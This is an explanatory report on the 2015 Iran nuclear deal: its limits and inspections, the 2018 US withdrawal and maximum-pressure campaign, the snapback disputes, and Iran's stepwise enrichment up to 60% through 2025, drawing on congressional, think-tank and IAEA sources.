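# The US withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and Iran's escalation afterwards

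## What the 2015 deal limited, how it was checked, and how the United States left

Iran reached the nuclear deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), in Vienna on 14 July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the European Union as coordinator. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and closer inspection, and in return the other parties lifted UN, EU and US sanctions. The United States left the deal on 8 May 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits in July 2019. *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026), a report by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress, describes the deal as "effectively no longer in force".

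The dispute began in 2002, when an Iranian exile group revealed nuclear facilities that Iran had not declared to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear material and facilities. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in 2006. Over the next four years the Council passed six resolutions demanding, among other things, that Iran stop enriching uranium. Iran ignored most of the demands. An interim accord in November 2013 froze most of Iran's nuclear programme while the parties negotiated. Iran has always said its aims are peaceful. US intelligence concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted a weapons programme in 2003 but was keeping open the option of developing nuclear weapons.

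### Enrichment and breakout time

Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that reactors and bombs need. Enrichment raises that share. Iran enriches uranium with gas centrifuges, which spin uranium hexafluoride at high speed to partly separate the lighter uranium-235 from the rest. Each centrifuge enriches the uranium only slightly, so operators link hundreds in a chain called a cascade. The same centrifuges can make fuel for power reactors (typically less than 5% uranium-235), fuel for some research reactors (20%) and weapons material (about 90%).

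Most of the work of enriching uranium comes at the start. Of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven are uranium-235. Ignoring losses, a plant has to remove about 810 of the other atoms to reach 3.67%, leaving 190. At 20% only 35 atoms remain, and at 90% about eight. This is why producing 20% uranium takes roughly 90% of the effort of making weapons-grade material, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran Nuclear Agreement and U.S. Exit*.

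Breakout time is the estimated time a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. It doesn't include the time needed to build the bomb, which former US officials have estimated at about another year. The amount of uranium needed is usually taken to be what inspectors call a "significant quantity", which the Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* gives as 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

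How long that takes depends on the number and type of centrifuges, the size of the starting stockpile, and how enriched that stockpile already is. Before the deal, the Washington Institute, a think tank, calculated the time for Iran. Producing one significant quantity from natural uranium takes about 5,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. Iran had about 9,000 working centrifuges of its first model, the IR-1, each able to perform at most one unit of work a year, so it would have needed six to seven months. Starting from its existing stock of 3.5% enriched uranium, it would have needed three months. Dividing the same 5,000 units among the 5,060 machines the deal allowed gives just under twelve months. This is only a rough check, because a permitted stockpile shortens the time, while rearranging the cascades and replacing broken machines lengthen it.

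Negotiators could have allowed more uranium and fewer centrifuges, or the reverse, and reached the same breakout time. US negotiators had instructions to push that time to one year and hold it there for a decade or more, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020). Before the interim accord, the US government had estimated breakout time at two to three months. In February 2016 the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, told Congress that it had risen to a year.

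The twelve months were meant to give other governments time to react if Iran dashed for a bomb, which is why supporters of the deal valued them, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020). The deal aimed to make such a dash harder and less attractive, according to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*. Nobody expected it to make one impossible, because Iran already had the know-how. The twelve-month figure also assumes that Iran would use its known plants, whereas US intelligence thought it more likely to use a secret one. Limits on known plants do little to address that risk, so much of the inspection system was meant to cover secret plants.

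### The limits and when they would lapse

The full text of the deal is an annex to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), which endorsed it. These are the main nuclear limits:

| Subject | Limit | Term | Lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpile | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, enriched to no more than 3.67% | 15 years | January 2031 |
| Enrichment level | 3.67% | 15 years | January 2031 |
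| Natanz, the main enrichment plant | 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges | 10 years | January 2026 |
| Fordow, an underground plant | No enrichment and no nuclear material | 15 years | January 2031 |
| Advanced centrifuges | Testing in small numbers, with no build-up of enriched uranium | 10 years, looser from 2024 | January 2026 |
| Plutonium | No reprocessing of spent fuel and no new heavy-water reactors | 15 years | January 2031 |

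The dates are counted from Implementation Day, 16 January 2016, when sanctions relief began after the IAEA confirmed that Iran had made the required cuts. Some summaries put them a few months earlier. *Implementation of the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (Erästö), for example, gives 2025 and 2030.

The stockpile limit applies to the total weight of the uranium hexafluoride gas, including the fluorine. The uranium alone weighs 202.8 kg, which is the figure to compare with later IAEA reports. Enriched to 3.67%, that uranium contains about 7.4 kg of uranium-235, less than a third of a significant quantity.

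By late 2013, Iran had installed about 15,400 IR-1 centrifuges at Natanz, along with about 1,000 of the faster IR-2m. The deal required Iran to remove the surplus machines and store them at Natanz under IAEA monitoring, but not to destroy them. It was stricter about the heavy-water reactor at Arak, which could have produced enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year. Iran had to remove the reactor vessel and fill its openings with concrete.

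The limits on advanced centrifuges would have loosened before they expired. From the end of year eight, Iran could build up to 200 IR-6 and 200 IR-8 machines a year, at first without rotors, the parts that spin. Six months later it could begin testing up to 30 of each. Its plans for the following years were in a separate document that the parties kept confidential until the Associated Press obtained it. Using that plan, the Institute for Science and International Security (2016) estimated that breakout time, which the deal was meant to keep at twelve months for the first decade, would fall to four months by year 13.

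### Inspection and its legal footing

Iran joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970. Article III of the treaty obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspection, and Iran concluded its safeguards agreement with the agency in 1974. The agreement is binding and did not depend on the 2015 deal. It requires Iran to declare all its nuclear material and the related facilities, and inspectors check that none of the material has gone missing. Its weakness is that inspectors work mainly from what the government has declared.

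The Additional Protocol, a further agreement between a state and the IAEA, gives inspectors more information and access to places the state has not declared. Iran signed one in December 2003, applied it without ratifying it, and stopped in 2006. Under the deal, Iran agreed to apply the protocol provisionally again and to seek its parliament's ratification in October 2023, eight years after the deal took effect. Until parliament ratified the protocol, Iran's commitment to apply it depended on the deal.

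Then came measures that existed only because of the deal, which itself describes them as "voluntary". They followed uranium and centrifuges through the whole chain of production:

- For 25 years inspectors could monitor all uranium ore concentrate, the product of the mills, until it reached the conversion plant at Esfahan.
- For 20 years they could keep count of every centrifuge rotor tube and bellows, with cameras and seals on the machines that make them.
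- For 15 years they could use online monitors that measure enrichment as it happens, and electronic seals that report their own status. They could also visit Natanz and Fordow daily.

The first two matter most for a secret plant, which would need both uranium and centrifuges. To supply one secretly, Iran would have had to build a second, hidden supply chain starting at the mine, or divert material from the chain that inspectors were watching.

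Iran could also have bought the parts abroad, so the deal set up a procurement channel to prevent unapproved purchases. Any state that wanted to sell Iran nuclear-related goods needed advance approval from the Security Council, after review by a working group of the parties. This control had a firmer legal basis because Resolution 2231 bound the sellers whatever Iran did, though only until October 2025.

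The deal also set a 24-day limit for settling disputes over access to undeclared sites. If Iran and the IAEA could not settle a request within 14 days, the Joint Commission, the deal's eight-member supervisory body, had seven days to advise on a solution, by consensus or by five votes. Iran then had three days to comply. The United States, the EU and the E3 (Britain, France and Germany) held exactly five votes between them, so the US withdrawal left the Europeans one vote short.

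Iran could drop the Additional Protocol and all the monitoring measures specific to the deal and still remain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it could not drop its safeguards agreement without leaving the treaty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production*, Iran stopped applying the protocol and the deal's measures in February 2021, and inspections have since been carried out under the safeguards agreement.

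Each government judged for itself whether Iran was complying with the deal. The IAEA reported what its inspectors found, but neither it nor the Joint Commission ruled on compliance.

### What the text provided if a party stopped performing

The JCPOA was a political commitment that no party ratified. The State Department told Congress that it was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement. The deal had no withdrawal clause, but three of its paragraphs covered what could follow if a party did not meet its commitments.

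In paragraph 26 of the deal, the US administration undertook not to restore the sanctions it had lifted, "consistent with the respective roles of the President and the Congress". The paragraph also records Iran's warning that it would treat the return of those sanctions, or new US sanctions over the nuclear programme, as grounds to stop keeping its commitments "in whole or in part".

Whether that wording gave Iran a right is debatable, because it reports only what Iran "has stated" and does not say that the other parties agreed. In November 2020 the E3 declared that they did not accept that Iran was entitled to reduce its compliance. The US government sided with Iran on this point. Its position, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, was that Iran could stop carrying out its commitments once US sanctions had returned.

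Under paragraph 36, either side can take a complaint to the Joint Commission, which has 15 days to resolve it. Foreign ministers, a three-member advisory board, or both at once then have another 15 days, and the commission has five more to consider the board's non-binding opinion. If the complaint is still unresolved after those 35 days and the complaining party considers it "significant non-performance", that party may stop performing its commitments in whole or in part, notify the Security Council, or do both. Because of the words "in part", Iran could abandon the limits one at a time and still say it was acting within the deal.

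Notifying the Council starts the procedure in paragraph 37 known as snapback. The Council must then vote on whether to continue the sanctions relief, and unless it adopts a resolution to do so within 30 days of the complaint, the six old resolutions return automatically. Any permanent member can veto that resolution, so a single complainant with a veto can bring the sanctions back. Restoring UN sanctions the ordinary way would need a new resolution, which Russia or China could veto. UN Security Council Resolution 2231 made snapback legally binding and set it to expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect.

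Only a participant in the deal could trigger the return of UN sanctions. The United States tried and failed in August 2020, two years after leaving, and the E3 succeeded in August 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Iran's Nuclear Program and 2025 UN Sanctions Reimposition*, 2026).

The deal's remedies were lopsided. Snapback restores UN sanctions on Iran no matter who complains, so an Iranian complaint about American conduct, if taken to the Security Council, could have restored sanctions on Iran itself. No clause could compel the United States to resume sanctions relief or compensate Iran for losing it. Iran's only real remedy under the text was to stop meeting its own commitments.

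### The US exit

US sanctions relief was easy to undo because most of it depended on presidential waivers. Congress had passed many of the sanctions as laws, and the deal did not require the administration to seek their repeal until October 2023. Until then, a president could restore those sanctions by ending the waivers.

A 2015 US law also required the president to certify to Congress every 90 days that Iran was keeping to the deal and that suspending sanctions remained proportionate. The Trump administration certified in April and July 2017. In October 2017 Trump refused to certify, on the ground that suspending sanctions was not proportionate. The United States remained in the deal because the sanctions waivers stayed in force, but the refusal opened a period in which Congress could have restored sanctions quickly. Congress did not restore them. In January 2018 Trump tied continued participation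 more explicitly to changes he wanted from Congress and the European allies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Decision to Cease Implementing the Iran Nuclear Agreement*.

On 8 May 2018, Trump announced that the United States would withdraw from the deal and signed a memorandum to begin restoring the sanctions (Trump, 2018, *Remarks on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*). He did not use the complaints procedure in paragraph 36 of the deal. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath of US Withdrawal from the Iran Agreement* quotes congressional researchers who concluded that he could have used the deal's provisions to stop carrying out US commitments, but chose to reimpose sanctions instead.

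The United States restored the sanctions in two stages to give companies time to wind up their business with Iran. Sanctions on Iran's purchases of dollars, its trade in gold and metals, and its car industry returned on 7 August 2018, and those on oil, shipping, the energy sector and dealings with the central bank followed on 5 November. The deal had lifted sanctions aimed at non-American firms, while most American firms had never regained the right to trade with Iran. The restored sanctions therefore affected European and Asian companies, whose own governments were still in the deal. Iran's president, Hassan Rouhani, had promised in May to keep to the deal's limits as long as the economic benefits continued. The IAEA continued to report until mid-2019 that Iran was within those limits.

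## Three accounts of the withdrawal and of maximum pressure

### The case for leaving

When Trump announced the withdrawal, he complained that "even if Iran fully complies," it could still come close to a bomb within a short time. He did not accuse Iran of exceeding the deal's limits.

Christopher Ford (2025), in *Snapping Back and Looking Forward*, argues that the deal strongly favoured Iran because the main limits on enrichment were due to end by 2031, while the other parties had promised to lift their nuclear sanctions for good. After 2031 Iran could have run as many advanced centrifuges as it liked, and enriched to any level, without breaking the deal. Snapback would also have expired by then.

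Ford, then a State Department official, toured European capitals with his colleague Brian Hook in late 2017 and early 2018 to propose a way to mend the deal. They wanted the E3 to promise to join the United States in imposing heavy sanctions if Iran's breakout time ever fell below twelve months, and ideally also if Iran pressed ahead with its missiles. The Europeans didn't want breakout time to shrink either, but they refused because they would have been punishing Iran for an expansion that the deal allowed. According to Ford, that refusal and a cache of Iranian weapons files that Israel had stolen ended any chance of the United States staying in the deal.

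Critics also objected to the deal's lack of limits on ballistic missiles and on Iran's support for armed groups abroad, and argued that sanctions relief paid for both. *Iran's Nuclear Disarmament* (Kittrie, Stricker and Taleblu, 2025), a monograph for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, says Iran gained access to as much as $150 billion. Trump said that Iran's military budget had grown by almost 40% since the deal. Ford puts Iran's payments to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, at about $700 million a year.

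The administration said it was leaving in order to get a larger agreement. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo (2018), in *US Sec. State Pompeo*, the text of a speech he gave on 21 May, made twelve demands:

- Three were nuclear. Iran had to give a full account of its past weapons work, stop enriching altogether, and let inspectors into any site in the country.
- One concerned missiles, and another the release of detained Americans and citizens of allied countries.
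- The other seven concerned Iran's conduct abroad. They included withdrawing its forces from Syria, ending support for Hezbollah, Hamas and the Houthis, and ceasing to threaten its neighbours.

In return, the United States would end the main parts of all its sanctions, restore diplomatic and commercial relations, and help modernise Iran's economy. Pompeo wanted the agreement to be a treaty so it would outlast Trump's presidency. He argued that a complete halt to enrichment was not an extreme demand, because the Security Council had demanded one in 2006.

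Ford also argues, with hindsight, that the withdrawal brought the crisis forward to a time when Western governments could still restore UN sanctions. Had everyone kept to the deal, he argues, those governments would have faced the same expanding Iranian programme in the 2030s, when they could no longer do so. He concedes that the withdrawal made them face a large programme much sooner.

### The case for staying

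Supporters of the deal judge it by a narrower standard. The Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026) proposes two tests for any nuclear agreement with Iran: whether its limits add significantly to the time Iran would need to build a bomb, and whether inspectors can detect a violation early enough for other governments to respond. The association considers the 2015 deal effective and faults Trump for abandoning it without a viable "Plan B".

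European governments said much the same at the time. In August 2018 Mogherini, Le Drian and colleagues (2018) wrote for the EU and the E3, in *Joint statement on the re-imposition of US sanctions*, that the deal was "working and delivering on its goal". The E3 shared the American worry about Iran's conduct in the region, which they were still calling destabilising in 2020, but they did not see it as a reason to give up the nuclear limits. According to the IAEA, its then head, Yukiya Amano, had warned in early 2018 that the deal's failure would be "a great loss" for nuclear verification.

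Critics also doubted that the new policy could work. The Soufan Center's *Pompeo Unveils Iran Strategy* (2018) pointed out that Iran had developed missiles and extended its influence while international sanctions were crippling its economy. It added that the demands went to the core of Iran's ideology and that Iran could not accept them. One critic quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2018) called Pompeo's speech "a grab bag of wishful thinking", and Iran called it a demand for regime change.

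Ford answers the point about earlier sanctions by arguing that pressure had twice produced nuclear concessions. Iran halted part of its weapons work in 2003, apparently for fear of sanctions or an American attack, and began negotiating a decade later under UN, US and European sanctions. But the second time, Europe had joined in with an oil embargo, and the deal let Iran keep some enrichment. In 2018 the United States was acting against Europe's wishes and wanted Iran to stop enriching altogether.

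### Iran's case

Iran says it kept to the deal for a year after the United States broke it. Rouhani had made Iran's compliance conditional on economic benefits, and Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader, wanted "practical guarantees" from the E3, according to *IAEA Report Reaffirms Iran’s Compliance with JCPOA* (2018), published by the Iranian news agency Tasnim. On 8 May 2019, exactly a year after Trump's announcement, Iran began to reduce its commitments. It called the reductions a remedy under paragraphs 26 and 36 of the deal, and said it would reverse them once it received the benefits it had bargained for.

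The E3 and the EU responded within days in a statement published by the German Federal Foreign Office. They wrote, "We reject any ultimatums," but also regretted the American sanctions. In January 2020 the E3 opened their own paragraph 36 dispute against Iran.

Iran's claim is strongest against the United States, which had restored the sanctions that paragraph 26 covered. The claim is harder to make against the E3, because they had kept their sanctions lifted and were promising to help trade continue. Iran, however, measured relief by the money and trade that reached it. The E3 had kept their word if they owed Iran only the legal freedom to trade, but not if they owed it the trade itself.

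### Was the deal working in May 2018?

Nearly all the evidence indicates that Iran was keeping to the deal's nuclear limits. Sixteen days after the withdrawal, the IAEA reported in *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2018) that Iran held 123.9 kg of enriched uranium, below the limit of 202.8 kg. Its inspectors found no enrichment above 3.67%, no more than the permitted 5,060 centrifuges at the main Natanz plant, and no nuclear material at Fordow. They had visited every undeclared location they needed to see. By the time the second round of US sanctions returned that November, the E3 counted twelve consecutive reports of Iranian compliance, according to the UK government's *Iran Nuclear Deal*. SBS reported that the stockpile had grown to 174.1 kg by May 2019, still within the limit.

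Trump had alleged "multiple violations" in October 2017. The IAEA, America's allies and the US government itself all said otherwise, according to Mediapart.

However, the inspectors had not concluded that Iran had no undeclared nuclear material or activities, and their May 2018 report describes that evaluation as "ongoing". They also encouraged Iran to be more "timely and proactive" in cooperating over access. They reported only that they were continuing to verify the deal's ban on certain work useful for designing a weapon. Kittrie and colleagues argue that the IAEA had too little authority to check that ban at all.

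Israel took a huge archive of documents from Iran, briefed American officials on it in early 2018, and made it public about a week before Trump's announcement. The files describe the Amad Plan, a programme to build five nuclear weapons of ten kilotons each, fit them to a missile and conduct an underground test. According to Ford, they also record the 2003 decision to shut down the formal programme and move some of the work, which also had civilian uses, into smaller successor projects.

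Much of the outline was already public. In 2011 the IAEA reported that it held over a thousand pages of documents on Iranian weapons work. It judged that Iran had pursued that work under a "structured programme" until the end of 2003, and that some of it might have continued afterwards. The archive added detail, and evidence that Iran had carefully preserved the results. It also made Iran's denials untenable. Weeks before the withdrawal, Foreign Minister Mohammad Javad Zarif had told an American news programme that Iran "never wanted to produce a bomb".

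The deal had called for a final IAEA assessment of this past work by December 2015. Kittrie and colleagues say that Iran failed to give truthful answers and that the other parties went ahead anyway. An IAEA visit to the Parchin military site that September supports their complaint. According to Ford, Iran let the team in only after renovating the suspect building, then kept them out of the room while Iranians supposedly took the samples.

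Iran had kept to the deal's limits but had lied about its past weapons work. The White House inferred from the archive that Iran had entered the deal in bad faith. That may be right, but old weapons files are not evidence that Iran enriched too much uranium or installed too many centrifuges between 2016 and 2018. Inspectors measured the stockpile and counted the centrifuges themselves, so they did not have to rely on Iran's honesty to verify those limits.

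The archive is stronger evidence against temporary limits. A government that keeps its weapons designs can wait for the limits to lapse and then needs less time to turn uranium into a bomb. The Institute for Science and International Security, cited by Kittrie and colleagues, believes there are as many as two dozen sites linked to the programme that inspectors have still not visited.

Yet it was the inspectors' job to find out what had happened at such sites. In 2018 the IAEA began asking Iran about four places where it might have used undeclared nuclear material. Kittrie and colleagues report that the agency eventually found Iran had done so at two of them, in breach of its safeguards agreement, and could not close its inquiries into the others because Iran did not cooperate. Inspectors need the access that the Additional Protocol gave them to pursue leads like these, and Iran was applying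 the protocol only because of the deal. Although the archive was a good reason to press Iran harder on its past, it was a weak reason to put that access at risk.

### What maximum pressure achieved

Under the campaign, the United States had imposed over 1,500 sanctions on Iran and its trading partners by 2021, according to a count that Ford quotes. The most damaging step came in May 2019, when Washington ended the waivers that had let some countries keep buying Iranian oil. Oil exports collapsed, the economy shrank and prices rose fast. Exports later recovered, mainly through sales to China.

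The fall followed a strong recovery. Ford reports that Iran's central bank put growth at 12.5% over 2016–17, after a contraction of nearly 6% over 2014–15. Still, sanctions do not account for all of the hardship. In May 2018, months before the first of the restored sanctions took effect, Pompeo described a plummeting currency, daily strikes and youth unemployment of 25%, and he blamed Iranian mismanagement. Some of the currency's fall may have reflected fear of the coming sanctions.

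The campaign's clearest success was abroad. About a year after it began, the New York Times reported that Iran had cut the pay of militiamen in Syria, one of whom had lost a third of his salary, and that Hezbollah employees had missed pay cheques. Ford, who quotes the report, counts this as proof that the sanctions reduced Iran's capacity to destabilise the region, but acknowledges that they did not persuade Iran to give up its nuclear ambitions.

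None of Pompeo's twelve demands produced the change he had asked for. Iran went on enriching, and by 2021 inspectors had less access than in 2018. Iran paid some of its allies less for a time but did not break with them. In 2025, Ford still listed Iran's support for Hezbollah and militias in Iraq. Iran also went on to supply missiles to Russia, according to Kittrie and colleagues. No broader agreement followed before Trump left office in January 2021.

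FDD's chief executive, Mark Dubowitz, blames the Biden administration, arguing in his foreword to the monograph that most of the nuclear expansion came after Biden took office and abandoned maximum pressure. The Arms Control Association, by contrast, sees Trump's return to talks in 2026, after going to war with Iran that February, as a tacit admission that neither sanctions nor bombing could make Iran give up enrichment.

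### Why European firms left anyway

The E3 and the EU tried to preserve the benefits promised to Iran. In August 2018 the EU updated its blocking statute, a 1996 law that forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions and allows them to sue for damages. But the statute could not oblige a company to trade with Iran. Firms could still withdraw for commercial reasons, and the risk of losing access to the American market gave them a strong one.

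The E3 then set up a payment channel called INSTEX, the Instrument in Support of Trade Exchanges. A European importer of Iranian goods would pay a European exporter selling to Iran, and a counterpart body in Iran would settle accounts there, so no money had to move between Europe and Iran or pass through an American bank.

This protected the payment but not the company, because Washington could still punish a company that used INSTEX by cutting off its other business. Almost every sizeable European company dealt with American banks or with someone who did. Ford argues that a company would have had to sever all those ties to be safe, which "no sane European company was willing to do". INSTEX ended up handling only humanitarian goods, which the United States permitted anyway, and completed a single transaction before its owners closed it.

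Because of this failure, Iran got little money from Europe's continued membership of the deal. The failure also showed that the United States could remove most of the deal's economic value on its own, even while all the other parties still supported it.

### Who could still restore UN sanctions

The United States had less influence in the Security Council than it had over banks. On 14 August 2020 it asked the Council to extend an arms embargo on Iran that was due to lapse in October. Only two members voted in favour, while two voted against and eleven abstained. Six days later Pompeo delivered a letter invoking snapback, which would have restored the embargo along with the other UN sanctions.

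The United States based its argument on the text of Resolution 2231, which names it among the "JCPOA participants" in a list that nobody had amended. Ford still thinks this was probably the stronger legal position. The E3 replied that the United States had ceased to be a participant on 8 May 2018 (United States Institute of Peace [USIP], 2020). The title of Trump's own memorandum supported them, since it included the phrase "ceasing United States participation". Iran's ambassador, Majid Takht Ravanchi, added that a state that does not fulfil its obligations cannot keep the accompanying rights, and that Washington had skipped the complaints procedure.

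Thirteen of the fifteen Council members wrote to reject the American claim. The Dominican Republic was the only member besides the United States that did not, according to Security Council Report's *September 2020 Monthly Forecast* (2020). The Council's president, Indonesia's ambassador, declined to take the matter further. The United States declared the sanctions restored, but no other major power agreed.

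In early 2018, while still a participant, the United States could have brought the sanctions back alone, since the resolution requires only that a participant "believes" another party's conduct to be significant non-performance. Doing so would have been politically difficult because inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying. By August 2020 Iran was over the limits, but the United States had given up its status as a participant.

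The E3 had kept theirs. In July 2025 they offered to extend the snapback deadline if Iran resumed negotiations, met its obligations to the IAEA and addressed concerns about its highly enriched uranium. They judged that Iran had not done enough, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint Statement by the Foreign Ministers* (2025). They notified the Council on 28 August, and the six old resolutions returned on 27 September. The United States joined the other G7 governments in welcoming the result (UK government, 2025).

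Russia and China dispute that the sanctions are back. Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reports their argument that Resolution 2231 expired in October 2025, ending the Security Council's consideration of the Iranian nuclear issue. France replies that the earlier resolutions had already come back into force by then, which the UN Secretary-General has acknowledged.

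The dispute has weakened enforcement. The restored resolutions provide for a panel of experts to monitor violations, but the Council never approved its members. On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to extend the panel's mandate by a year, although eleven members voted for it. The sanctions remain in force, according to the Associated Press's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026). The United States and the E3 could now set up a monitoring team outside the Council, as several governments did for North Korea after Russia ended UN monitoring there in 2024.

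## How Iran's enrichment grew, and why the Vienna talks did not reverse it

In May 2018 Iran held 123.9 kg of enriched uranium, none of it enriched above 3.67%. By 13 June 2025, the day Israel attacked, it held an estimated 9,874.9 kg, including 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60%, according to the IAEA. The early increases were small, and Iran announced them in advance and offered to undo them. Iran moved to 20% and 60% enrichment after November 2020, and the rival accounts disagree most about why it did so.

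### From the ultimatum to 60%

On 8 May 2019 Iran dropped the limits on its stocks of enriched uranium and heavy water, and gave the remaining parties sixty days to restore the banking and oil business it expected from the deal. If they did not, Iran would also drop the limit on enrichment level, and then others "step by step". Iran's Supreme National Security Council set out these terms in *SNSC in a Statement Addressing Nuclear Deal Parties* (2019).

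Days earlier, the United States had made the stockpile limit harder to keep by revoking the waivers that let Iran ship surplus enriched uranium and heavy water abroad. Erästö records that the UN Secretary-General called the revocation contrary to Resolution 2231. Iran could still have diluted the surplus uranium or enriched less. Instead it quadrupled its rate of production, according to The Iran Primer, a website of the United States Institute of Peace.

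| Date | Step | What inspectors found | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2019 | Iran passes the stockpile limit | IAEA verified 205.0 kg; the limit was 202.8 kg | US sanctions and the end of the export waivers |
| 8 July 2019 | Iran enriches above 3.67% | IAEA confirmed the breach; Iran put the level at about 4.5% | The sixty days run out |
| September 2019 | Iran collects enriched uranium from advanced centrifuges | Some machines running and others ready by 26 September | A second sixty-day deadline |
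| 9 November 2019 | Iran enriches at Fordow | 1,044 IR-1 centrifuges in use by late January 2020 | A third deadline |
| 5 January 2020 | Iran drops the limit on centrifuge numbers | No resulting change by early March | A fourth deadline |
| 4 January 2021 | Iran enriches to 20% at Fordow | Production confirmed | The law of December 2020 |
| 17 April 2021 | Iran enriches to as much as 60% at Natanz | IAEA confirmed production; Iran put the level at 55.3% | Sabotage at Natanz on 11 April |

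The announcement of 5 January 2020 came two days after an American drone strike killed General Qassem Soleimani. The Arms Control Association's *Iran Abandons Uranium Limits* presents it in that context, but the sixty-day timetable already pointed to a step in early January. The Iranian government's *I.R. of Iran's Fifth Step Statement on JCPOA Commitments Reduction* (2020) declared that the programme no longer faced any operational limits. But two months later inspectors had seen no change as a result, and Iran was still running no more than 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges at Natanz, according to the IAEA report in the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2020). The stockpile kept growing, from 372.3 kg in November 2019 to 1,020.9 kg in February 2020 and 2,443 kg that November, though Iran enriched none of it above 4.5%.

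On 27 November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist who had led the Amad Plan. Iran blamed Israel. Five days later the Guardian Council, which vets Iranian legislation, approved a law on the nuclear program. The killing "likely accelerated" the law, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Passes Nuclear Law*. Its full title was "Strategic Action Plan to Lift Sanctions and Protect Iranian Nation's Interests", as translated in the National Iranian American Council's *Iranian Parliament Bill on Nuclear Program*. The law ordered the production of at least 120 kg of uranium enriched to 20% each year; 120 kg would contain 24 kg of uranium-235, just short of a significant quantity. It also required the government to stop applying the Additional Protocol if oil and banking sanctions were still in place two months later.

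Rouhani called the bill to accelerate enrichment detrimental to diplomacy (Crisis Group), and his government lobbied against it (The Iran Primer, *New Iran Law Accelerating Enrichment*). In late December the government was still delaying the law, and Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of the atomic energy organisation, was asking where the money would come from (Esfandiari, *Iran's Government Delays Implementation Of Law*, 2020). The government gave way on 31 December, citing the law in its letter to the inspectors (IAEA, *Iran Begins Enriching Uranium to 20 Percent at Fordow*, 2021). Four days later, Iran began enriching to 20 percent in the same 1,044 IR-1 centrifuges it had been using at Fordow for a year (IAEA, 2021).

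Iran began enriching uranium to 60% less than a week after an explosion at Natanz. The explosion, on 11 April 2021, cut the power and damaged centrifuges, and Iran again blamed Israel. Iran told the inspectors of its plan on 13 April and was producing the material by 17 April. Rouhani said Iran could enrich to 90% that same day if it chose, but that it did not want a bomb.

Iran's stock of 60% uranium grew slowly at first, reaching 43 kg by May 2022 and 121.5 kg by February 2024. On 5 December 2024, Iran began feeding 20% uranium instead of 5% into the centrifuges at Fordow that made 60% uranium. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2025) calculated in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* that output there rose almost sevenfold. They thought Iran could keep this up for only about six months, because it was using 112 kg of 20% uranium a month and making only 12 kg of it.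 According to the IAEA, Iran added 133.8 kg of 60% uranium between February and May 2025, more than its entire stock in February 2024.

### How close 60% is to weapons grade

Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, only about 12 remain at 60% enrichment, and reaching 90% means removing just four more.

The standard formula for enrichment work also allows for the uranium-235 that a plant loses in its waste. If waste from the first stage contains 0.3% uranium-235, and the later stages leave nothing poorer than natural uranium, the shares come out as follows:

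| Enrichment level | Share of the work to 90% already done | Share left |
|---|---|---|
| 3.67% | 73% | 27% |
| 20% | 92% | 8% |
| 60% | 98% | 2% |

The step from 20% to 60% cut the remaining work by about three-quarters, though it looks small in the middle column. The earlier step from 3.67% to 20% had cut it by nearly the same proportion. Enriching to 60% also had little civilian purpose. Of all the 60% uranium Iran had made by May 2025, only 1.6 kg was in targets irradiated in the Tehran research reactor. According to the IAEA, Iran is the only state without nuclear weapons to have produced uranium at this level.

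Published breakout estimates fell accordingly. In 2018, with Iran inside the limits, the estimate was twelve months. By November 2020 the Institute for Science and International Security put it at about three months, and in September 2021 its worst case was about one month. In June 2022 the Arms Control Association estimated less than ten days, and in March 2025 Albright and colleagues estimated less than a week for the first 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium. These estimates rest on different assumptions about how smoothly Iran's centrifuges would run, so a gap of a few days between two of them means little.

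By 2022, the bigger concern was that Iran might produce enough material for a bomb between two inspections, as the Arms Control Association warned. The association estimated that making a weapon would still take another one to two years, but that work is harder to detect than enrichment. It also counted 43 kg of uranium enriched to 60% as enough for one bomb after further enrichment. By that measure, Iran had enough for about ten bombs by June 2025.

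### What drove the growth

Pompeo and Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association, both quoted in The Iran Primer, thought Iran was using its nuclear programme to get something from other governments. Pompeo called the steps Iran took in 2019 extortion, meant to make other countries accept its conduct in the region. Davenport thought Iran was pressing the Europeans for the economic benefits of the deal, and argued that a state racing for a bomb would not have left the inspectors' monitoring in place.

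The dispute over why Iran enriched uranium to 20% and then 60% is harder to settle. Mark Dubowitz and others who supported the withdrawal point out that Iran took both steps after Biden's election, and argue that it no longer feared American pressure. Defenders of the deal answer that Iran complied for a year after the withdrawal and then moved in small steps it could reverse. They say it went to 20% only after assassins killed Fakhrizadeh, and to 60% only after saboteurs struck Natanz.

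Which US president was in office for most of the growth in Iran's enrichment depends on how growth is measured. By November 2020, breakout time had already fallen from twelve months to three, which was most of its eventual decline. But Iran then held only a quarter of the enriched uranium it would have by June 2025, and none of it was enriched to 20% or 60%.

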